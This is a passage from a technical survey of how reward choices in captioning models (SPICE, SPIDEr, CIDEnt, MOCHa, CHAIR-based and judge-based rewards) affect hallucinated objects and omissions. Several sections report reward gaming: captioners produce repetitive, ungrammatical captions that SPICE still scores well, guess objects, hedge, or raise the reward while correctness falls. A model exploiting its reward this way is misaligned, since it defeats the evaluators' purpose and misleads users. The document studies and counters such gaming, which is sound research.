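| Mixture | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.332 | 1.002 |
| SPIDEr | 1.000 | 0.251 | 0.322 | 1.042 |

Without tags, the mixture beat SPIDEr on every metric the server reported, but human raters preferred SPIDEr. Three raters graded each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority grade counted. The cross-entropy captioner wrote "not bad" captions for 38% of the images. Captioners trained on either reward did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the mixture by four percentage points (p = 0.014). Human-written captions reached 87% on a separate set of images. The tags raised SPIDEr's CIDEr-D score but not its ratings.

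Liu and colleagues say SPIDEr did better because it measures both fluency and meaning. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the raters did not judge a captioner trained on CIDEr alone. SPIDEr adds SPICE to CIDEr, but it also leaves out BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, and that may have helped. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, found that people rated a video captioner trained on BLEU below its cross-entropy version.

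SPICE also contributes less than CIDEr to SPIDEr. Liu and colleagues weighted the metrics in the mixture to have about the same magnitude, but did not do this for SPIDEr. A good captioner of the time scored about 1.0 on CIDEr and 0.2 on SPICE, so a 10% improvement in CIDEr raised the reward five times as much as a 10% improvement in SPICE.

Zha, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning*, compared CIDEr and SPIDEr as rewards for self-critical training of a region-based captioner. Using SPIDEr instead of CIDEr raised SPICE from 21.6 to 23.1 and lowered CIDEr from 126.4 to 125.3. They kept CIDEr for most of their experiments because SPICE is very slow to compute. They did not count how often the captions named objects that were not in the pictures.

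### Captions that run on to the cut-off

Liu and colleagues excluded the captioner trained on SPICE alone from the server results and the human ratings because its captions were detailed but often ungrammatical and full of repeated phrases. They printed its captions for five photographs. The table shows an excerpt from each caption, with the full SPIDEr caption for comparison.

| Photograph, according to the references | From the SPICE caption | SPIDEr caption |
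|---|---|---|
| A fire truck in a street | a bus on the street with a bus on the street | a red fire truck is on a city street |
| An umbrella by a field | a person holding a kite in a field with a kite | a blue umbrella sitting on top of a field |
| A cyclist pulling a dog in a cart | a group of people on a large group of people | a man standing next to a dog in a truck |
| People with game controllers in an office | a man in a chair holding a nintendo wii remote | a group of people playing a video game in a living room |
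| A man with a large book | a laptop on a table with a laptop computer | a man sitting at a table with a book |

Liu and colleagues cut captions off at 30 words, and all five SPICE captions reach that limit. They end in fragments such as "with a" and "on top of", so the captioner had evidently not learned to end a caption.

Pasunuru and Bansal also got long, repetitive phrases when they used SPICE as a reward for video captions. The problem is therefore not specific to Show and Tell or to the way Liu and colleagues assigned a value to each word.

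### Why repetition costs so little

SPICE's scene graph has one node for each kind of object in a caption, however often the caption mentions it. Anderson and colleagues chose this design so that a wrong number of objects would count as only one error. "A bus on a street" yields three tuples, for the bus, the street and the relation between them. Repeating the phrase adds no tuples. Joining the two copies with the word "with" adds at most one, a false relation between the street and the bus. One more wrong tuple lowers the score of the earlier example caption only from 0.25 to 0.24.

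The SPICE reward also encourages longer captions. Adding a phrase raises the expected SPICE score if its tuples have more than about a one-in-eight chance of matching, and the repeated words before it barely lower the score. CIDEr-D's length penalty, however, leaves a 30-word caption with only 0.4% of its score against a ten-word reference, which explains why adding CIDEr to the reward was enough to stop the repetition.

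Anderson and colleagues had warned that developers could game SPICE with captions that list objects, attributes and relations but ignore grammar. They suggested adding a measure of fluency where captions might not be well formed. Liu and colleagues say a metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE's strong correlation with human judgments is evidence mainly that it gives good captions high scores. The repeated phrases show that a captioner trained on SPICE can also get high scores for captions that people don't consider good.

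Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, gamed SPICE without any training. Their program ran an object detector and listed the results in a fixed sentence, such as "There is a tennis ball, court and person". Limited to ten common kinds of object, including walls, sky and shirts, it scored 0.11 on 1,076 densely labelled images, compared with 0.10 for a captioner by Luo and colleagues. With 500 kinds of object, it scored at least 0.3. These scores show that SPICE fails to judge the writing. They do not show that it rewards false objects, because the sentences list what a detector found in the image.

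Results with other metrics suggest that SPICE penalises repetition especially lightly, though training on other metrics can also cause it. In *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning*, a penalty for repetition raised CIDEr considerably and SPICE only slightly. *CIDEr-R* (2021) shows that captioners trained on CIDEr-D repeat words when each image has a single reference caption, apparently to match the reference's length.

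Using the image in the reward does not prevent the problem either. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) found repeated words and broken grammar in the captions of models trained on rewards based on CLIP, the image-text matching network. A captioner trained on CLIPScore alone scored 1.1 on CIDEr, where good captioners exceed 100.

### Whether a SPICE reward adds unsupported objects

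Liu and colleagues did their experiment before CHAIR existed and did not count unsupported objects, so their human ratings are only indirect evidence. A caption was "bad" if it contained obviously hallucinated objects, activities or relationships, or if it missed the main subject. The higher ratings for SPIDEr could therefore mean fewer false objects, fewer omissions or both.

The table gives a rough count of unsupported objects in the five printed examples. It covers only the 80 categories that CHAIR uses, and an object counts as unsupported if none of the printed references mentions it.

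| Training | Objects named | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7 | 2 (bus, laptop) |
| Mixture | 7 | 1 (bus) |
| SPICE | 13 | 5 (bus, person, kite, chair, laptop) |
| SPIDEr | 9 | 1 (truck) |

The captioner trained on SPICE alone named the most unsupported objects and eight supported ones, the same number as the captioner trained on SPIDEr. Five hand-picked photographs are weak evidence, and the office may well have contained a chair that no reference mentioned. Still, a low break-even probability encourages guesses like the kite and the person holding it.

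No published study appears to report CHAIR, or human ratings of correctness alone, for a captioner trained on SPICE or SPIDEr, so the evidence on SPICE is indirect, and it conflicts. The break-even probability in the earlier examples was 0.125 for SPICE and 0.23 for CIDEr, so SPICE should encourage more guessing. But SPICE correlates better than CIDEr with human ratings of correctness, and Rohrbach and colleagues found that it tracks the absence of unsupported objects more closely.

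An experiment by Wang and colleagues adds some support for SPICE. They took the ten best captions from beam search and penalised those to which a language model gave a high probability without the image, which favours captions specific to the photograph. The table shows the scores before and after this penalty.

| Captioner | CIDEr | SPICE | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.1 → 106.4 | 20.6 → 20.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
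| Luo and colleagues | 112.4 → 110.9 | 20.3 → 20.3 | 11.9 → 10.8 |
| AoA | 129.1 → 128.2 | 22.8 → 22.8 | 10.4 → 9.3 |

Each fall in CHAIRs is within sampling error on its own, but CHAIRs fell for all three captioners. CIDEr also fell each time, while SPICE hardly changed. Rewarding CIDEr would therefore have discouraged the change, while rewarding SPICE would have neither discouraged nor encouraged it.

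For a captioner trained on SPICE alone, the break-even argument deserves more weight than the correlations, which come from captions by systems that were not trained on SPICE. The repeated phrases show how different the captions can be after training on SPICE alone. Training on CIDEr also raised both TopDown's SPICE score and its CHAIRs, so a higher SPICE score does not guarantee fewer unsupported objects. Training on SPICE alone would probably make a captioner name more unsupported objects, but how many more is unknown.

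SPIDEr should behave much more like CIDEr than like SPICE. Suppose a caption scores 1.0 on CIDEr and 0.25 on SPICE, and guessing the bench has the same effects as in the earlier examples. A match adds 0.52 to CIDEr and 0.13 to SPICE, while a miss subtracts 0.15 from CIDEr and 0.02 from SPICE. The break-even probability for the sum is 0.21, close to CIDEr's.

The nearest direct test uses a large vision-language model and much longer captions. In *SC-Captioner*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B to write a caption and then correct it. One of their rewards was CAPTURE, which, like SPICE, combines F-scores for objects, attributes and relations. They measured precision against a broad list of objects that people had checked, so this precision is close to 1 − CHAIRi. The table shows results for the corrected captions on 500 images.

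| Reward | Object precision | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| CAPTURE | 79.8% | 64.4% |
| Bonuses for correct changes | 77.5% | 67.6% |
| Bonuses, with penalties for mistakes | 80.2% | 66.0% |

With CAPTURE as the reward, the model named more of the objects in the reference captions, and the share of named objects that were wrong rose from 19.5% to 20.2%. That rise is small enough to be chance. It may have been small because the reference captions were so detailed. The model already had a CAPTURE score of 0.62. By the rule for F-scores, which applies only roughly here, a guess would raise the score only if its chance of matching was above half of that, or about 31%. That is much higher than the chance needed under SPICE on COCO.

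The other two rewards compared the first caption with the corrected one. Both gave bonuses for adding what the reference mentioned and removing what it did not. With bonuses alone, 22.5% of the named objects were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues also penalised wrong additions and removals, the share fell to 19.8%, and the model kept most of the gain in recall.

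## Adding a penalty for contradiction to the reward

SC-Captioner's penalties depend on matching objects between captions. Researchers had earlier tried to penalise false statements in short captions using natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, "a dog is asleep on a sofa" entails "an animal is on a sofa", contradicts "the dog is running", and is neutral towards "the sofa is red", which could be true or false.

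### Correcting CIDEr with an entailment test

Pasunuru and Bansal noticed that CIDEr gives high scores to captions with a single, badly wrong word. During training, their video captioner produced "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" for a video of a man and a woman, and the caption scored 192.5. They designed a reward called CIDEnt, which subtracts a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, if no reference caption entails the generated one:

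$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases}\text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } \text{Ent} < 0.33\\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ent is the caption's highest entailment probability across the references. They set $\lambda$ to roughly the average CIDEr of the cross-entropy captioner. With scores multiplied by 100, that was 45 on MSR-VTT, which has 20 references per video, and 75 on YouTube2Text, which has about 40.

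The whale caption had an entailment probability of 0.02, but even the larger penalty would leave it with a score of 117.5, well above the average. The score for "A monkey pulls a woman", which describes a video of a monkey pulling a dog's tail, would drop from 116.4 to 41.4. The penalty therefore matters less when the rest of the caption matches very closely.

The table compares captioners trained in three ways. The share of penalised captions is the gap between the two scores divided by $\lambda$, which assumes the published scores use the same penalty as training.

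| Dataset | Training | CIDEr | CIDEnt | Captions penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | Cross-entropy | 44.6 | 34.4 | 23% |
| MSR-VTT | CIDEr | 51.0 | 37.4 | 30% |
| MSR-VTT | CIDEnt | 51.7 | 44.0 | 17% |
| YouTube2Text | Cross-entropy | 83.9 | 68.1 | 21% |
| YouTube2Text | CIDEr | 89.4 | 69.4 | 27% |
| YouTube2Text | CIDEnt | 88.6 | 71.6 | 23% |

On both datasets, training on CIDEr raised the share of captions that no reference entails by more than sampling error would explain. Adding the penalty lowered that share. A caption can be true even if no reference entails it, so these shares are not rates of false captions.

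Human judges compared pairs of captions for 250 MSR-VTT videos and chose the one more relevant to the video. They preferred captions from the model trained on CIDEr to those from the cross-entropy model for 21.6% of the videos, and the reverse for 13.6%. They preferred CIDEnt, which adds the penalty, to CIDEr by 18.4% to 11.6%. The remaining pairs were ties, and both differences were statistically significant. Training on CIDEr made the captions more relevant, even though more of them went beyond the references, and the penalty improved relevance further. Judges may also find a caption less relevant because it leaves something out, so the ratings do not measure correctness alone.

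### MOCHa's three-part reward

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, applied a related idea to pre-trained image captioners. Their method, MOCHa, gives each sampled caption the reward

$$r = \alpha\, r_f + (1-\alpha)\, r_a + \beta K.$$

- The contradiction term is $r_f = 1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the caption contradicts a reference, averaged over all the references. The probability comes from BART, a language model fine-tuned for natural language inference. The term ranges from 1 for no contradiction to −1 for certain contradiction.
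- The similarity term, $r_a$, is a rescaled BERTScore. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the closest word in the other caption, and combines precision and recall in an F-score.
- The drift term is $K = -\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the captioner now gives the caption and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training. It discourages the captioner from moving far from its original behaviour.

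For the main results, Ben-Kish and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which weights contradiction and similarity equally, and chose a $\beta$ between 0.004 and 0.06 for each captioner. If training has made a caption ten times as probable, $K$ is −2.3, which lowers the reward by 0.01 to 0.14.

An invented example shows how the contradiction term could discourage guessing. Suppose that naming an uncertain object raises $r_a$ by 0.06 if it matches the references and lowers it by 0.02 if it doesn't. With similarity alone, naming the object raises the expected reward if the chance of a match is above 25%. Now suppose that a miss also raises $p$ by 0.1, which lowers $r_f$ by 0.2. With equal weights, a match adds 0.03 to the reward and a miss subtracts 0.11, so the chance of a match must be above about 79%.

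The captioner is trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a method related to self-critical training that limits how far each update can change the probability of a caption. The captioner samples ten captions for each image, and training makes those that score above the average of the ten more likely. The image network stays fixed, so any improvement must come from how the captioner uses the existing visual features.

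### Small improvements in four captioners

Ben-Kish and colleagues started from four captioners already fine-tuned on COCO without a reward: two sizes of BLIP, its successor BLIP-2, and GIT. The table shows results on the Karpathy test split before and after training with MOCHa, using a beam size of five.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Contradiction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP Base | 87.5 → 91.3 | 2.8 → 2.5 | 2.6 → 2.2 | 0.206 → 0.176 |
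| BLIP Large | 138.4 → 139.6 | 3.5 → 3.1 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 0.244 → 0.206 |
| BLIP-2 | 144.3 → 144.3 | 2.6 → 2.3 | 1.7 → 1.4 | 0.207 → 0.199 |
| GIT Base | 128.1 → 128.4 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 0.284 → 0.221 |

The published table has GIT's two CHAIR scores swapped, probably by mistake, since the printed values would imply that GIT names fewer than one labelled object per caption on average.

CHAIRs fell for all four captioners. Each fall is within sampling error, but the average fall of 0.3 points is nearly two standard errors. CIDEr rose or stayed level, so the captions matched the references no worse than before.

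Petryk and colleagues' method, which skips captions with doubtful objects, lowered BLIP Large's CHAIRs further, to 2.8, but it checks only the 80 COCO categories. On OpenCHAIR, which covers about 2,400 kinds of object, the method left the hallucination rate at 19.2%, while MOCHa lowered it to 18.3%.

Some of the benefit carried over to another dataset, Flickr30k. Without further training, BLIP Large's contradiction probability there fell from 0.335 to 0.296, and CIDEr hardly changed. But the same kind of contradiction score was used in the training reward, so this drop is weaker evidence than a separate count of unsupported objects would be.

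### Training with one term removed

To find out what each term contributes, Ben-Kish and colleagues retrained BLIP Large with parts of the reward removed. They also replaced PPO with self-critical training while keeping the full reward.

| Version | CIDEr | BERTScore | Contradiction probability | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MOCHa | 138.4 | 0.679 | 0.244 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 0.682 | 0.206 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
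| No contradiction term | 142.3 | 0.691 | 0.249 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| No similarity term | 132.9 | 0.660 | 0.174 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| No drift term | 98.9 | 0.620 | 0.135 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-critical training | 127.6 | 0.664 | 0.212 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Without the contradiction term, the captioner got the highest CIDEr and CHAIRs in the table. Its CHAIRs was 0.9 points higher than before training (2.3 standard errors) and 1.3 points higher than with the full reward (3.4 standard errors). CHAIRi rose by about a fifth, so most of the rise in CHAIRs came from a higher error rate per object named, not from naming more objects.

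Rohrbach and colleagues found the same pattern for TopDown, with a different similarity score as the reward. The two scores may not encourage guessing equally, because CIDEr gives no credit for a wrong noun, while BERTScore can give partial credit if the noun is related to one in the references. Given a photograph of a vintage car with surfboards in a field, the version without the contradiction term described "a surfer standing near" the car, and the full version mentioned people.

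Caption length may explain part of the difference, since longer captions have more room for false objects. In a separate comparison, BLIP Large's captions averaged 20.4 words with no weight on contradiction, 12.8 with equal weights and 9.7 with no weight on similarity. But CIDEr-D's length penalty would cut the score of a caption of about 20 words to a quarter against a ten-word reference, which is hard to reconcile with a CIDEr of 142.3. The lengths may therefore come from captions generated in a different way from those that received that score.

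Removing the similarity term lowered CHAIRs to 2.3 but made captions vague. For the vintage car, the captioner wrote "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties", which describes too little to contradict much. Removing the drift term had a similar effect. That version described a painting of oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher as "a painting of some items". Its CHAIRs was 1.9, but CIDEr fell by 40 points, so the low CHAIRs is not evidence of a better captioner.

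### Objects that no reference mentions

Ben-Kish and colleagues argue that details which contradict the references are guaranteed to be hallucinations. But a hallucination need not contradict the references, even if the references and the inference model are always right. For example, if the reference is "a woman talking on a phone", a caption that falsely adds that she is sitting on a bench does not contradict it. Adding the bench would leave $p$ unchanged, and the break-even probability in the invented example would stay at 25%.

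The contradiction test should work better when a false object replaces something the references describe. In one example, BLIP Large described a man on a couch as talking on a cell phone, and after MOCHa training it described him as using a laptop. A reference that mentions the laptop would probably contradict the first caption.

An entailment test would penalise the bench because no reference implies it, but it would also penalise a real bench that no annotator mentioned. Under Chen and colleagues' model, if three in ten people would mention an object, the chance that every reference leaves it out is 17% with five references and less than 0.1% with 20. The test is therefore less likely to penalise real objects in video captions, which have many references per video, than in COCO captions.

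More references do not remove the problem completely, because CIDEnt requires a single reference to entail the whole caption. If one annotator mentions a guitar and another a hat, a true caption that mentions both may still get the penalty.

Contradiction scores can also be too strict. Before training with MOCHa, BLIP Large's average contradiction probability was 24%, but only 3.5% of its captions contained an unsupported object according to CHAIR. Some of the gap could come from wrong actions, colours and numbers, which CHAIR doesn't measure. The inference model may also treat two true captions as contradictory when they describe different parts of the same picture.

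### Rewards that use the image

A reward that compares the caption with the image can give credit for true details that the annotators left out. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used CLIPScore as the reward, which is the similarity that CLIP computes between an image and a caption. To prevent repeated words and broken grammar, it added a second score from a small network trained to tell human captions from scrambled ones. Given a photo of a street full of cyclists, the captioner mentioned a blue sign that was in the picture but in none of the human captions.

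Human judges looked at 50 images from a collection of web photographs and compared its captions with those of captioners trained in other ways. Ten people judged each pair. The table shows which caption they thought described the objects better.

| Compared with | CLIP reward better | Other caption better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 52.0% | 36.6% | 11.4% |
| CIDEr reward | 55.2% | 32.8% | 12.0% |

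The judges may have preferred a caption because it named more of the objects in the picture or because it named fewer that were not there. The paper does not count objects of the second kind. The judges preferred the CLIP-reward captioner by a wider margin over the CIDEr captioner than over the cross-entropy one, even though training on CIDEr had raised the recall of object words from 13.0% to 23.1%. This could mean that the CIDEr captioner made more mistakes on these web images, as VinVL did on unfamiliar ones, but 50 images are too few to tell.

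*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* introduces PAC-S++, a version of CLIPScore trained further on real and generated captions and images. In the swapped-noun test that Hessel and colleagues used, PAC-S++ gave the true caption the higher score 90.2% of the time, against 87.2% for CLIPScore. It should therefore be better at detecting wrong nouns, but this paper also doesn't count unsupported objects in the captions of models trained to maximise its metric. Neither paper shows that an image-based reward makes a captioner name fewer absent objects.

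### The reward or the optimisation

The experiments with BLIP Large suggest that training makes captioners name more absent objects mainly when the reward lacks a penalty for contradiction, rather than because optimising any reward has this effect. With the same captioner and algorithm, training on similarity without the contradiction penalty raised CHAIRs from 3.5 to 4.4, while training on the penalty without similarity lowered it to 2.3.

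The algorithm matters too. Self-critical training on the full reward lowered the contradiction probability, but CHAIRs ended at 3.8, slightly above where it started, and CIDEr fell by almost 11 points. Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Their table has only one result for each version, so the difference could also come from the settings or the random seed.

They did not train BLIP on CIDEr, with or without the contradiction term, which would have been the most direct test. They compared BLIP with CIDEr-trained versions of COS-Net, CIIC and UpDown with object labels, and all three name unsupported objects more often than BLIP does. But BLIP had much more pre-training, so the gap does not measure the harm done by CIDEr.

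CIDEnt comes closest to the missing test because it changes the CIDEr reward itself. Its entailment penalty reduced the share of captions that went beyond the references, and judges found the captions more relevant. The form of the reward seems to matter for longer captions too, since *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that it affected the balance between false statements and missing facts.

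## Using CHAIR itself as the reward in large vision-language models

A reward can also count the unsupported objects directly. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train InstructBLIP, a large vision-language model that uses the language model Vicuna-7B. They asked it for detailed descriptions, which averaged 110 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about nine words for captions from the 2018 captioners. Before this training, six in ten of its descriptions of COCO photographs named an object that was not there.

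Nguyen and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged. They trained 20 vectors that act like an extra prompt before the instruction, along with a small layer that predicts the reward. They used PPO, the same algorithm as MOCHa. The model received its reward at the end of each description and a penalty at every token for moving away from its original word probabilities.

### Rewarding precision or an F-score

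One version of the reward was 1 − CHAIRi, the precision of the named objects. Another was the F-score of precision and coverage, so the model also had to name the objects that were in the picture. The table shows the results on COCO.

| Reward | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 27.1 | 71.3% |
| Precision | 14.4 | 6.3 | 20.6% |
| F-score | 17.8 | 6.8 | 70.2% |

The precision reward gave the lowest hallucination rates, but the descriptions left out four-fifths of the objects. The break-even probability for precision predicts this. If the probability that the picture contains a dog is 98% and the probability that it contains a frisbee is 90%, adding the frisbee lowers the expected reward, so naming only the most probable object maximises it.

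Naming an object raises the expected F-score if the probability that the object is in the picture is more than half the current score. The average precision and coverage in the table correspond to an F-score of about 0.72 before training and 0.80 after, so this threshold rose from roughly 0.36 to 0.40. The frisbee is well above it, but a bench with a 30% chance of being in the picture is below it. SPICE scores are much lower, so naming the same bench would raise the expected SPICE score. Nguyen and colleagues also scored the objects against COCO's labels, so a cup that no annotator mentioned still counted as correct.

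A threshold of 0.4 would allow many wrong guesses if the model were often unsure, but 93% of the objects it named were supported. The model must therefore have been able to tell most of its false objects from the real ones. Training mainly changed which objects it mentioned. Training could hardly have improved its ability to recognise objects, because the image network and the language model did not change.

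The precision reward may have worked even less well than its CHAIRi suggests. COCO photographs contain about 3.5 labelled categories on average, so a coverage of 20.6% means roughly 0.7 correct objects per description. Since 14.4% of the descriptions had at least one unsupported object, at least one in six of the different objects named was wrong, compared with one in sixteen according to the published CHAIRi. The published figures could still be right if the descriptions repeated the same correct object, or if CHAIRi was averaged over descriptions and those that named no objects counted as error-free. The same calculation for the F-score version agrees with its published CHAIRi.

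Nguyen and colleagues put instructions such as "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image" before the prompt, without any training. This lowered CHAIRs from 59.1 to 45.1, but it also lowered coverage from 71.3% to 63.1%. The F-score reward lowered CHAIRs much further and reduced coverage by only about one percentage point.

### Adding overlap metrics to the object reward

Nguyen and colleagues then added two overlap metrics to the F-score reward, BERTScore with a weight of 1 and METEOR with a weight of 0.1. Among experiments with large vision-language models, this one comes closest to testing whether an overlap reward makes a model name objects that are not in the picture.

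| Reward | CHAIRi | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 85.8 | 1.1 |
| Object F-score | 6.8 | 86.9 | 1.5 |
| Object F-score and BERTScore | 6.9 | 90.5 | 1.8 |
| Object F-score, BERTScore and METEOR | 6.9 | 92.4 | 6.6 |

BLEU more than quadrupled and SPICE rose from 11.0 to 14.6, while CHAIRi hardly changed. Descriptions can therefore match the references much better without an increase in the share of objects that are unsupported.

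An invented example shows why the overlap metrics had so little influence on guessing. Suppose an image has four labelled objects and a description names three of them and nothing else, for an F-score of 0.86. Naming another object raises the score by 0.14 if it is there and lowers it by 0.11 if it is not, so the break-even probability is 0.43. One noun in a long description changes BERTScore very little. If a match adds 0.01 and a miss subtracts 0.003, the break-even probability for the combined reward is 0.42. The object term therefore still determines which objects are worth naming, while the overlap metrics mostly affect the wording.

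Nguyen and colleagues did not train a version on BERTScore and METEOR alone, so their experiment can't show the effect of these metrics without the object term. In the MOCHa experiments, a BERTScore-based reward without the contradiction term made BLIP Large name more unsupported objects.

They also don't report CHAIRs, coverage or length for the combined reward. METEOR compares the descriptions with COCO's short reference captions, and they kept its weight low because it might favour short descriptions. If it did so here, part of the rise in BLEU would have come from shorter descriptions, which may also have lost some coverage.

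### How far the object reward generalises

The reward and the test use the same kind of object list, COCO's 80 categories, so the low CHAIR scores are weak evidence about other objects. One printed example suggests that the training may also help with objects outside the list. For a photograph of a skier, the untrained model invented a snowboarder, spectators, trees and a chairlift. After training, it described the skier as alone on the slope and also left out the trees and the chairlift, neither of which is on the list. But the reward does not check relations or attributes, and the trained model described some zebras in another photograph as "standing on top of each other".

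Visual Genome has labels for many more kinds of object than COCO. When the reward and the test both used these labels and longer reference descriptions, the share of descriptions with an unsupported object fell from 72.0% to 43.0%. The improvement was much smaller than on COCO, and the reward and the test again used similar object lists.

When Nguyen and colleagues took the object lists for the reward from a detector instead of human labels, CHAIRs still fell, to 25.5 with one detector and 22.3 with a slightly better one. With human labels and a different model, LLaVA, CHAIRs fell from 62.7 to 22.2.

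Each version had only one training run, so the 0.1 difference in CHAIRi between the rewards with and without overlap metrics is too small to interpret. The F-score reward also shortened the descriptions from 110 to 81 tokens. Shorter descriptions have less room for false objects, but coverage fell by only one point, which suggests that most of the missing text did not name labelled objects correctly.

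The paper reports a 41% reduction in hallucination, but this is the percentage-point drop in CHAIRs, from 59.1 to 17.8. The relative reduction is 70%. In the comparison of rewards, the starting value is 60.9 instead of 59.1, apparently because the prompts differed.

### Scoring the whole caption or each claim

A list of objects covers only part of a detailed description, so some researchers have a second model judge the text. The result depends on what the judge is asked to score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026) compares two approaches using a captioner based on Qwen3-VL-32B. The captioner had first learned to imitate descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro, which also served as the judge.

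Both approaches used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several captions for the same image (eight here) and rewards those that score above the group's average.

In the whole-caption approach, the judge gave each caption one score from 0 to 10, either with a reference caption for comparison or with the image alone. In the claim-by-claim approach, the judge listed the differences between the caption and a reference, checked each against the image, and recorded the errors in both texts. A false statement counted 1.6, an omission 1.25 and an error of style 1. With $D$ differences and weighted error totals $E$ for the caption and $E_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the two claim-based rewards are

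$$R_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{E}{1.6D}, \qquad R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E - E_{\text{ref}}}{3.2D}.$$

Suppose the judge finds five differences. The caption has one false statement and one omission, for a total of 2.85. The reference has one omission, for a total of 1.25. The reward is 0.64 by the first formula and 0.40 by the second. Only the second formula gives the captioner extra credit for mentioning something true that the reference leaves out.

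Whole-caption scoring quickly reduced the number of false statements, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. The table shows F-scores on a separate captioning test for objects, object counts, and the average over nine aspects of the image.

| Training | Objects | Number of objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 81.2 | 44.1 | 69.5 |
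| Whole-caption score, with reference | 79.8 | 37.0 | 67.9 |
| Whole-caption score, image only | 74.8 | 31.1 | 65.8 |
| Claims, relative to the reference | 82.8 | 49.8 | 71.5 |
| Claims, own errors only | 79.5 | 45.6 | 69.3 |

The judge in whole-caption scoring was instructed to penalise hallucination more than omission, which by itself encourages caution. The claim-based rewards also penalise hallucination more, but their weights let us calculate how much caution they encourage. Suppose a detail is in the image with probability $q$, and the judge catches every error. Leaving the detail out lowers the reward by $1.25q$ on average and naming it lowers the reward by $1.6(1-q)$, so naming it is better if $q$ is above 0.56.

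The next table compares three sets of weights for the relative reward, using 160 images with human-written descriptions. The break-even probabilities come from the same calculation.

| Weights for omissions and false statements | Break-even probability | False statements per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1.25 and 1.6 | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
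| 1.5 and 2 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties for false statements reduced them and increased omissions, as expected. False statements fell by more than omissions rose, so total errors dropped from 2.67 to 2.24 per caption. The captions changed more than expected from such small shifts in the threshold. The captioner may have been nearly undecided about many details, or the result may vary between training runs.

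Captioners can also avoid errors by hedging. An extra penalty for phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" cut their frequency from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words.

Gemini 3 Pro both assigned the rewards and counted the errors in the 160-image test, so the captioner may have learned to write captions that Gemini in particular scores highly. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87% of them. GPT-5.2's counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for false statements but only 0.33 for missing facts, so the figures for omissions are less certain.

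### Rewards for answering questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a caption for being useful. A language model without access to the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and the reward is the share of correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way raised the average accuracy of answers based on its captions from 39.9% to 48.3% across 11 tests, level with a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family.

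This reward gives the captioner little reason to avoid guessing. If a question has four options and the caption doesn't help, the language model may pick the right one a quarter of the time. A guess in the caption then raises the expected reward if it is more than 25% likely to be right. A false statement that has no bearing on any question does not lower the reward.

*CCCaption*, from February 2026, reports that when question answering was the only reward, the correctness of the captions fell late in training while the reward kept rising. It therefore combines a reward for completeness, based on questions from several models, with one for correctness. To compute the correctness reward, a program splits the caption into short claims and a judge model checks each against the image. Correctness has 95% of the weight in the paper's formula.

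The table shows the effect of using each reward alone. Completeness is the share of questions a model could answer from the caption, and correctness is the score for the caption's claims.

| Reward | Completeness, charts | Correctness, charts | Completeness, images with text | Correctness, images with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
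| Correctness | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On images with text, the correctness reward alone lowered completeness by almost ten points, a milder form of what happened when Nguyen and colleagues rewarded precision. The completeness reward had a mixed effect on correctness. Using both rewards together improved all four scores, though results on charts and images with text may not hold for everyday photographs.

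Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRL*, 2026) found that the captioner trained by Xing and colleagues wrote captions about three times as long as the original model's. These longer captions were more useful for answering questions but did worse when a judge compared them with other models' captions.

Ye and colleagues' own reward combines three scores: how well the caption's claims match the image (precision), how much of a reference caption it covers (recall), and how well it is written (language). Without the precision score, the reward includes no check against the image, so training on it is a modern counterpart to training on an overlap metric.

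| Reward | Combined score for correctness and completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 131 |
| Precision, recall and language | 52.0 | 203 |
| Recall and language | 41.2 | 163 |
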